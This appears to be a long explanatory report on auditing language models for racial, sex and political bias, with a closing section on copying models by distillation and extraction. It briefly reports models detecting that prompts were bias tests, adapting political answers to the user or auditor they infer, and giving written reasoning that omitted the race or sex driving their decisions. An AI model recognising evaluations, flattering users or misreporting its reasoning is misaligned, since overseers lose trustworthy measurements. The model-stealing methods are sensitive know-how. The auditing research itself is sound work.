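Lukk's FairFund-Bench (2026), a test based on appeals for charitable aid, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If this reversal were general, an auditor could get either result by choosing the format. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for it in hiring, lending and medical triage. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate applications from 1 to 5, give yes-or-no decisions, and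 rank applicants in groups of four. Their main test, fixed before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring would change sign between rating and ranking.

Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal. The gap differed between the two formats by 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, so this test alone could have missed a reversal of the size Lukk reported. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Hiring ratings did lean towards Black names by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties in their rankings, which earlier side-by-side audits did not, so some of the original reversal may have come from forcing models to choose between equal candidates.

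Being listed first did raise an applicant's rank, by 0.11 places on average. Measured in standard deviations, this effect was about twice the largest effect of race or gender in the rankings, but the data cannot establish that it was really larger, so the paper's title overstates this result. Even so, an auditor who always listed the white applicant first would have mistaken the advantage of going first for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order so that each group appeared equally often in each place.

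When four applications differed only in the name or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked later what these requests were for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A ranking of otherwise identical applications therefore doesn't show how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical.

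One of the paper's checks produced a false finding. Under a reworded instruction, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points below white ones. The researchers then noticed that their schedule had given the Black names weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the rewording changed the gap by only 0.01 points.

### One odd name and 1,386 comparisons

A name can also suggest a person's age, social class or region. Keita and colleagues add education, income and citizenship to this list, and point out that "Mrs." reveals marital status. They used at least 670 different full names for each group so that no single name could account for the result.

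*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) focuses on pain because doctors in the United States have long given minority patients less treatment for it. In the first study, four open-weight models read six cases of acute pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The patient was a man or a woman and was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, with two names for each group. The researchers compared every answer with the one for a white man in the same case, using the same random seed.

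When given names, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated all seven other groups as being in slightly more pain than white men. Nearly all of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.133 points above him but only 0.010 points above Todd Walsh, the other white man. If the researchers had used Greg Baker alone, they might have reported a bias against white men. The difference between the two names is small, and the researchers did not test it formally, so it illustrates how a false finding could arise but does not prove that one did.

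The second study was much larger. Young and Matthews added 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an existing test set. They ran 24 configurations of 17 models, each configuration being one model at one reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the Q-Pain cases, the models rated the pain, decided whether to offer an opioid and chose a low or high dose. The researchers collected 58,080 answers in three days in November 2026, for less than $15 in API charges.

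This gave them 1,386 comparisons with white men. If no model had any bias and the comparisons were independent, about 69 would still have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, but only 25 did. The figure of 69 is only a rough guide, because all seven groups share the same reference answers and the comparisons are therefore not independent. No difference remained significant after Young and Matthews applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant.

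That result depends on which comparisons the correction covers. When the researchers corrected only across the seven groups within each combination of configuration, cue and outcome, six differences remained significant. All six appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race, and all favoured Black patients, who got a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men. The study-wide correction is right for asking whether language models in general show this bias, but a hospital planning to use this DeepSeek model would have good reason to test it again on new cases.

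### No difference detected, or shown to be equal

A difference can fail to reach significance because the model treats two groups alike or because the auditor has too little data. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and calls the groups equal only if the whole confidence interval for the difference (by convention the 90% interval) lies within that margin. An audit with too little data fails the test because its interval is too wide.

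For pain ratings, Young and Matthews set the margin at one point, half the change that earlier research had found to matter to patients. All 574 differences in the two case sets of the second study passed. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 would also have passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. This is good evidence that the models rated pain almost equally, but some of it is weaker than it looks. In the first study, Llama 3.2 3B gave each case one fixed rating, whoever the patient was, so it could not show a bias.

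The evidence on opioids is much weaker. In the first study, with only six cases, the data could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The Q-Pain cases narrowed the range:

| Differences from white men, out of 238 | Equal within 10 points | Equal within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid offered | 229 | 170 |
| High dose recommended | 222 | 118 |

A ten-point margin is so generous that the 2.12-point hiring gap Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo would count as equality. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for anyone else to receive more offers. For opioid decisions, the study detected no difference that remained after its main correction, but it did not show that the models treated the groups equally.

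An auditor can also test an audit's sensitivity by planting a bias of known size in the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their triage rankings, their analysis estimated it at 0.48. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, but with an interval that included zero. Their audit could therefore reliably detect large biases but might have missed small ones.

Young and Matthews found far larger differences between models than between patients. For the same white men, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. The same Gemma weights recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when a different provider served them at higher numerical precision. An audit of one configuration is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both have the same model name.

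### A null result that hid a gap

Sometimes a test finds no bias because its design keeps any bias from showing. In a trial run, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score in each case. The models mostly copied that score instead of making their own assessment, so every group got nearly the same rating. The researchers removed the scores before the main study.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found a more worrying case in hiring. They gave models real résumés with different names, asked whether to interview the applicant, and included an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the racial gaps were close to zero. Then they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral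 Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over four versions of the anti-discrimination instruction. The largest average in the study was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 with particular versions of the instruction. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

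Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's text left gaps of about the same size, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the gaps. The racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, but it returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

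Karvonen and Marks then edited the internals of four open-weight models. They had each model read short texts about people of different races and sexes, and averaged its internal activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race, and another for sex. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

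where u has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every applicant has the same value, b, along that direction, and the rest of the activation is unchanged. The researchers did this in every layer and for every token.

The gaps fell to under 1 point in most tests and stayed below 2.5 points in all of them. The edit also reduced a gap between college affiliations, such as Morehouse (a historically Black college) and Emory, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college, which would be hard to establish from outputs alone. Scores on a standard knowledge test dropped by at most half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. An ordinary API doesn't allow this edit, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models.

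These average gaps of up to 12 points and the gaps of 0 to 3 points that Gao and colleagues found in models released since 2024 can both be true. Gao and colleagues tested mostly different models on short applicant profiles, and they named the employer but included no description of its culture and no rule about selectivity. Their significant gaps were in the same direction, favouring Black applicants and women.

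The same small influence of a name can also produce gaps of very different sizes. Suppose a Black name raises the logit of "yes" by 0.4 relative to "no". For a strong applicant, this might raise the chance of an interview from 93% to 95%. If a stricter prompt makes the same applicant borderline, it could raise the chance from 45% to 55%. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation, and they found the interactions between parts of the prompt hard to predict. Context sometimes matters less. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the modest gaps in its researchers' audit of teacher hiring persisted when they changed the evaluation prompt or described the school district as mostly white. An auditor cannot know in advance how much the context will matter, so they have to test the prompt that the employer actually uses.

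### What a sound audit reports

Anyone reading an audit needs enough detail to rule out these errors. It should report:

- the full prompt, including any system prompt and company text, with the model version, provider, reasoning setting, temperature and dates;
- the signed gap with its confidence interval, and the flip rate next to the noise floor for both versions of the prompt, separately for each kind of decision;
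- results for each cue, with several names per group and a check that no single name produces the gap;
- evidence that every group had equally good applications and appeared equally often in each list position;
- how many comparisons the auditor made, which ones they had planned, and how they corrected for the number;
- for any claim of equal treatment, the margin, the reason for choosing it, and the smallest margin the data would support.

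Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend alternating the versions in random order, so that a change in the service during the audit does not affect one group more than another.

Most of this costs little. Measuring the noise floor for one version of the 16 medical cases took 800 calls to the model, which would cost about $38 at the earlier résumé example's price of 4.8 cents per query. Getting the employer's real prompt may be harder, since outsiders usually cannot see it.

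## Political slant, where no neutral answer is agreed

In a hiring audit, an unbiased model gives the same answer for both names. But people disagree about what an unbiased answer on immigration or abortion would look like, so an auditor has to choose a standard before measuring political slant.

### Opposed requests are rarely equal

Changing the political side of a request changes what the model has to write, unlike changing the name on a résumé. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five questions on each topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On the Mexican border, the strongly liberal user asks why the country is "funding racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The strongly conservative user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. Both users are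 angry, but the first wants a justification of current spending and the second proposes a new use of the military. Good answers to the two would differ, so an auditor who finds one longer or warmer cannot easily tell how much of the difference is slant.

Requests that match in tone can still differ in the relevant evidence or the risk of harm. If a user asks what research supports each side of a dispute, an honest answer will be longer for the side with more research. A model may write a joke about bankers but refuse to write a similar one about refugees because it could demean a vulnerable group. People would disagree about whether that refusal is slant or decency.

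### Four standards and one voting law

Auditors use four main standards:

- **Equal treatment:** the model helps equally well with mirrored requests from opposing sides.
- **Public opinion:** the positions in the model's text match those of the population.
- **Factual accuracy:** the model's statements are true, whichever side they help.
- **Readers' judgement:** readers from several parties find the text neutral.

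In an invented example, 80% of voters support a law requiring photo ID at polling stations, 20% oppose it, and research shows that people very rarely impersonate other voters. An auditor asks a model for one essay in favour of the law and one against. The essay in favour is persuasive but adds that impersonation is very rare, while the essay against has no such caveat. The auditor then asks 100 times for an essay "about" the law, and 80 of the essays favour it. Readers rate these open essays from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), and the average rating is +1 among Democrats, +0.5 among independents and 0 among Republicans. Every factual statement in all the essays is true.

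| Standard | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Only the essay in favour has a caveat | Slanted against the law |
| Public opinion | 80% of open essays and 80% of voters favour the law | No slant |
| Factual accuracy | No false statements | No slant |
| Readers' judgement | An average rating of +0.5 | Slanted towards Republicans |

Changing the model to meet one standard can make it worse by another. Removing the caveat would make the two essays more equal, but an essay that plays on fear of impersonation would then mislead readers. If half the open essays opposed the law, Democrats might find them fairer, but the essays would no longer match public opinion.

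Each standard also has a weakness. Strictly equal treatment would require equally good essays for and against racism. Public opinion differs between countries, and majorities can be wrong. Readers with a false belief may see a correct answer as slanted. An accurate essay can still mislead through its choice of facts, and an error rate alone doesn't measure slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when Forum AI tested four chatbots, nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. To measure slant, an auditor would also have to count which side each error helped.

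### Questionnaires

Many early audits gave models questionnaires written for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that ten of twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to choose an option. When they gave ten models the statements and options without forcing a choice, five models picked an option at most once, and the most compliant model picked one for 76% of the statements. In most of the replies without a choice that they examined, the model wrote that it could not hold opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

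The researchers then compared forced choices with free text, such as blog posts, from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The free-text prompts still told the model to take a clear stance, so the comparison shows the effect of the answer format, not what the models would write without that instruction.

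Part of the change may come from a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) counts 25 right-leaning and 10 left-leaning statements among the test's social items, so a model that merely agrees less will look more socially liberal.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends questionnaires, arguing that they allow consistent large-scale comparison and that different questionnaires find a lean in the same direction, though it concedes that they miss open-ended reasoning. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly support this, since the direction of the lean was fairly reliable but its size was not. Both models stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question, but their exact positions moved by more than the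 distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

Törnberg and Schimmel also compared models with public opinion, using a measure called the Wasserstein distance. For a question with K equally spaced options in order, it is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / (K − 1)

Here F(k) is the share of the model's answers in the first k options, G(k) is the same share for a group of people, and the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. Suppose Democrats split 70–20–10 between "support", "neither" and "oppose", Republicans split 20–20–60, and a model always answers "support". Its distance is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 from Democrats and (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 from Republicans. The model is closer to Democrats but more one-sided than they are, and a model that always gives the same answer cannot exactly match a divided public.

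In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave 1,540 survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 500 questions that most divide the parties, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

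The paper concludes that models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking, and that by default they infer an academic who expects liberal answers. Answers clearly depend on the user's stated identity, although a model could also interpret a sentence presenting the user as a Republican as an instruction to answer like one. The claim that models infer an academic by default is weaker. On the 30 most partisan questions, presenting the user as an ordinary American or a retiree moved answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as presenting the user as a Republican did. The liberal lean therefore seems to persist when the user is not an academic.

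### Ordinary writing requests

People often ask chatbots to write something, but rarely to fill in a questionnaire. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 request templates and 212 political issues from real conversations and combined them in neutral, positive and negative wordings to make 2.49 million prompts. They ran about a quarter of the prompts through eight models, five times each, and had one of those models, Llama 3.1 70B, classify the stance of every reply.

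On neutrally worded requests, GPT-4o-mini gave the same kind of reply at least half the time for 180 of the 212 issues. For 111 of these, that reply took a side. Nearly everyone would want some of these replies, such as those against domestic violence. But the models also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans.

The researchers had data on 20 issues from iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. The models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on 17 of them. On the death penalty, the models leaned much further left than Democrats, who were almost evenly split. These 20 issues may not represent US politics as a whole, and the website's volunteers may not represent voters.

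In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They collected 148,302 replies from six models on 107 policy proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. On the proposal to require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models averaged about zero.

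The party comparison has a weakness. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, never zero. A model that always wrote balanced text would score zero on every proposal, so its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's positions. The party with the mildest positions would look closest, whatever its politics. This matters most for OpenAI's model, which wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals.

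### Asking readers and real users

Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to judge the political slant of models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, comparing answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Readers found Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans.

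Readers from both parties saw the lean, so Republican sensitivity cannot fully explain it. They could still have mistaken unwelcome facts for slant. The researchers think this unlikely because their topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle. Readers may also not notice what an answer leaves out when they know little about the subject.

In June 2026 the Washington Post ran a test modelled on this research. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that even Grok, which is marketed as conservative, made left-leaning arguments more often on average. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according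 to AInauten's summary, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. This limit penalises a model that would have presented the other side in a longer answer.

An OpenAI model wrote the most balanced text in the Swedish study, but another gave very one-sided answers in the Post's test. The tests also differed in language and answer length, so neither result should be generalized to ChatGPT as a whole.

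Both tests also used APIs, while most people use an app that may remember their earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, describes an audit in the accounts of 160 users just before the November midterms. Each user sent the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Two models rated the answers for slant. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. These results are preliminary, but the shift from memory is small compared with the effect of stating one's party in the prompt.

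### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The test does not grade factual accuracy. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models, and that strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

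The company also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. These include replies about recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, up to 1% of political replies could still show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat opposing political views equally, using 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so the comparison with GPT-5 may favor Claude.

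A model with a high score can still lean to one side on open questions, because the test measures how well it argues each side when told which side to take. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that other measures might give quite different results.

Using models as graders is another concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two models can agree because they share a slant. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The same concern applies to the Princeton audit, though less to its comparison of memory on and off, because a constant slant in the grader would affect both settings equally.

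### State-aligned answers in Chinese models

A left–right scale can miss a model that avoids or softens criticism of a government. In *IssueBench*, models differed most on two issues, both about China. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B often wrote neutral text about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly negative. Qwen usually wrote positively about China's political system and almost never negatively. Röttger and colleagues ran Qwen's public weights themselves, so a filter on Alibaba's servers cannot explain the difference. Their prompts were all in English, so the result does not show how Qwen would answer in Chinese.

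An auditor can look for the source of such behaviour by sending the same questions, in Chinese and English, to a model's downloaded weights and to the developer's hosted version. If only the hosted version refuses, the likely cause is a filter or a system prompt. If the downloaded model also refuses, the cause is probably training. A higher refusal rate in Chinese could come from a filter for Chinese keywords, but not if the downloaded model shows the same gap. The auditor also needs to ask matching questions about other governments, because otherwise a model that avoids all violent history would seem to be protecting one state.

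Omissions are harder to count than refusals, since a fluent answer about a protest may leave out that people died. Auditors can list in advance the facts a full answer should contain, then check how many appear.

Refusal rates also need careful interpretation. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 2.9% of requests, the highest rate of the six models. It also returned 1,720 blank replies, nearly all because it had reached the length limit. Counting those as refusals would have raised its rate to almost 10%. The requests concerned Swedish politics, so even the genuine refusals are little evidence of Chinese censorship.

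### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sets two principles for the language models US agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means accurate answers to factual questions and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

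Schaul reports that the order raised fears among Democrats that AI could start tilting to the right. Conservatives who accuse chatbots of bias can object that the order has changed too little, citing the Post's results and Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which found that chatbots other than Grok had not changed much in response to the political shift in Washington. Hall, one of the researchers behind the reader study, objected in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet said what counts as ideological bias, how to test for it, or how to keep the policy from becoming a form of state censorship.

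The two principles can also conflict. In the photo ID example, the caveat about impersonation makes one essay more accurate but the pair less equal. The ban covers only judgments that developers build in intentionally, and an audit of outputs can measure a lean but cannot show that anyone intended it. Röttger and colleagues make this point about same-sex marriage, which all the models they tested supported. Developers may have trained the models to favour the Democratic position, or to encourage fairness and kindness, with that support as a side effect.

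## Three meanings of copying a model

Copying a model can mean any of three results. The copy may do a task as well as the original, it may give the same answers as the original, including the same mistakes, or it may contain some of the original's weights. People often take evidence of one of these results as evidence of another.

### Ten questions, two copies

Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions and gets eight right. Two copies of it also get eight right:

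| Question | Correct answer | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | A |
| 2 | D | D | D | C |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | C | C | C |
| 6 | A | A | A | A |
| 7 | D | D | D | D |
| 8 | B | B | B | B |
| 9 | A | D | D | A |
| 10 | C | B | B | C |
| Right answers | | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Same answer as the original | | | 10 | 6 |

Both copies have an accuracy of 80%. Fidelity is how often a copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is right. It is 100% for Copy A and 60% for Copy B.

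Accuracy does put limits on fidelity. If the original is right on a share a of the questions and the copy on a share b, fidelity must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. The lower limit holds because both models must be right on at least that share of the questions. The upper limit holds because any difference in accuracy means some disagreement. Two models that each score 80% can agree on anything from 60% to 100% of the questions. Two models that each score 95% must agree on at least 90%, even if they are unrelated. High agreement on easy questions is therefore weak evidence of a faithful copy.

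Fidelity is even harder to measure when a model's answers are random. In the earlier résumé example, the model gave a 7 with a probability of 55%, an 8 with 33% and a 6 with 12%. A perfect copy, with the same probabilities, would match the original's grade on a single run only a little over 42% of the time. A crude copy that always answered 7 would match it 55% of the time. A fair test of fidelity for such a model has to compare how often the original and the copy give each answer over many runs.

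Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found a real counterpart to the two copies. They used six methods to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the replies of a 70-billion-parameter one, with 1,000 queries each. One method used the teacher's full replies, and another used only the answers extracted from them. The two students had almost the same average accuracy on six tests, 61.10% and 61.05%. But their replies to open-ended prompts had similarity scores with the teacher's of 0.337 and 0.073, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Similarity is a looser measure of fidelity than matching answers because it also counts wording, and the prompts were different from the accuracy questions. The result still shows that a student can learn to solve the teacher's problems without learning to write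 like the teacher.

Which result matters depends on the copier's purpose. A company that wants a cheap résumé grader needs accuracy, and would prefer a copy that avoids the original's mistakes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) associates accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance, in which an attacker studies the copy to find weaknesses in the original. Some auditors also want fidelity, because they train a surrogate to study in place of a model whose internals they cannot inspect.

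*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* also gives a reason training alone does not produce perfect fidelity. Training involves randomness, some of it in the hardware, so two runs of the same procedure give slightly different models. For small networks, the researchers avoided this problem by calculating a copy directly from the original's outputs, and the copy agreed with the original on every test example.

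A copy is functionally equivalent to the original if it gives the same output for every possible input. It may still have different weights, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on attacking neural networks through hardware faults, notes that for many types of network, queries alone cannot recover the exact weights.

### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

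Distillation usually starts with a student that already writes fluently, such as a model with public weights. After collecting the teacher's answers, the copier often discards the bad ones. Training then goes through the rest one token at a time. At each token, the software shows the student the prompt and the part of the teacher's answer so far, and reads off the probability q that the student gives to the teacher's next token. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y(1), y(2) and so on, the loss is

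L(text) = − Σ log q(y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1))

where the sum runs over every token in the answer. The loss is large when the student gives the teacher's words a low probability. An algorithm then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of answers.

If the teacher also returns its probability p for every token in the vocabulary, the copier can use a different loss:

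L(probabilities) = − Σ Σ p(i) log q(i)

The inner sum runs over all tokens i in the vocabulary, and the outer sum runs over the positions in the answer. This loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

In the résumé example, suppose that before training, the student gives a 6 with a probability of 40% and a 7 or an 8 with 30% each. The teacher happens to answer 7. For both losses, the target probability minus the student's probability gives the direction in which training pushes each logit. With text alone, the target is 100% for 7 and zero for the other grades.

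| Grade | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the text "7" | Push from full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 40% | −0.40 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 55% | 30% | +0.70 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 33% | 30% | −0.30 | +0.03 |

Training on the text lowers the student's probability of an 8, although the teacher gives an 8 slightly more often than the student does. If the copier repeated the query many times, this error would average out, because the teacher would write "8" a third of the time and the average update from text would equal the update from full probabilities. One query that returns probabilities therefore gives the copier what would otherwise take many queries.

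The standard version of this method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though the idea of training a small model on the predictions of larger ones dates to 2006. The standard version raises the temperature of both models during training. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probability for a 6 rises from 12% to 21%, so the unlikely grade has more influence on the student. Softer probabilities also produce smaller adjustments to the student. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes the usual remedy of multiplying the loss by the square of the temperature.

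An experiment in the 2015 paper measured how much a teacher's probabilities can improve training. A speech recognition model trained on all the available data classified 58.9% of short stretches of test audio correctly. Accuracy fell to 44.5% when the model was trained on only 3% of the data with ordinary labels, but was 57.0% when it was trained on the same 3% with a teacher's probabilities as targets. The teacher had been trained on the full data set, so its probabilities passed on some of what it had learned from the other 97%.

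The leading language model APIs of 2026 rarely return full probabilities, so outsiders copying a model mostly train on its text. They can get more training signal from each query by asking for longer answers, because every token adds a term to the loss.

### Early copies learned style more than ability

The first targets were much simpler than language models. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, credit Tramèr and colleagues (2016) with simple attacks that often worked on logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. For example, a logistic regression turns inputs x into a probability p through the equation log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b, where w and b are its weights. With two inputs, the model has three unknown weights, so an attacker can recover the whole model by making three suitable queries and solving the resulting equations.

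Researchers next copied language models. According to a comparison of methods in *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Krishna and colleagues (2020) copied language classifiers of about 340 million parameters by querying them with natural and synthetic text, without needing logits.

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small public models on its answers and announced that these models were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own copies. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The copies initially looked excellent in blind comparisons, where human raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

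Tests with known answers gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the scores were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter base model | 20 |
| The same model after training on broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| The same model after training on about 6,000 similar factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

Broad imitation made the model worse at recalling facts, while imitation aimed at one kind of question closed almost two-thirds of the gap. The broad copies did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the copy trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The raters had apparently rewarded confident, well-organised answers without noticing the errors.

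Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. They advised building better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Their evidence supports this for small models and everyday conversations, but they acknowledged that better ways of choosing or training on the data might change the result.

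### Reasoning traces changed the picture

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Two months later, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) reported that simple distillation could reproduce much of o1-preview's mathematical ability. The researchers fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model that already specialised in mathematics on tens of thousands of long worked solutions from OpenAI's models.

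| Model | AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 13 | 87.2% |
| o1-preview | 12 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 | 90.0% |

According to the paper's title, the copy surpassed o1-preview, but its lead was one problem in 30, which could easily be chance. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the solutions used for training came from a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21 of the problems, so the copy was well behind its teacher. OpenAI hid o1-mini's reasoning trace and showed only a summary, which the researchers had the model expand, so they trained on a reconstruction of the reasoning. The table also omits the base model's score, so it cannot show how much of the copy's ability came from the teacher.

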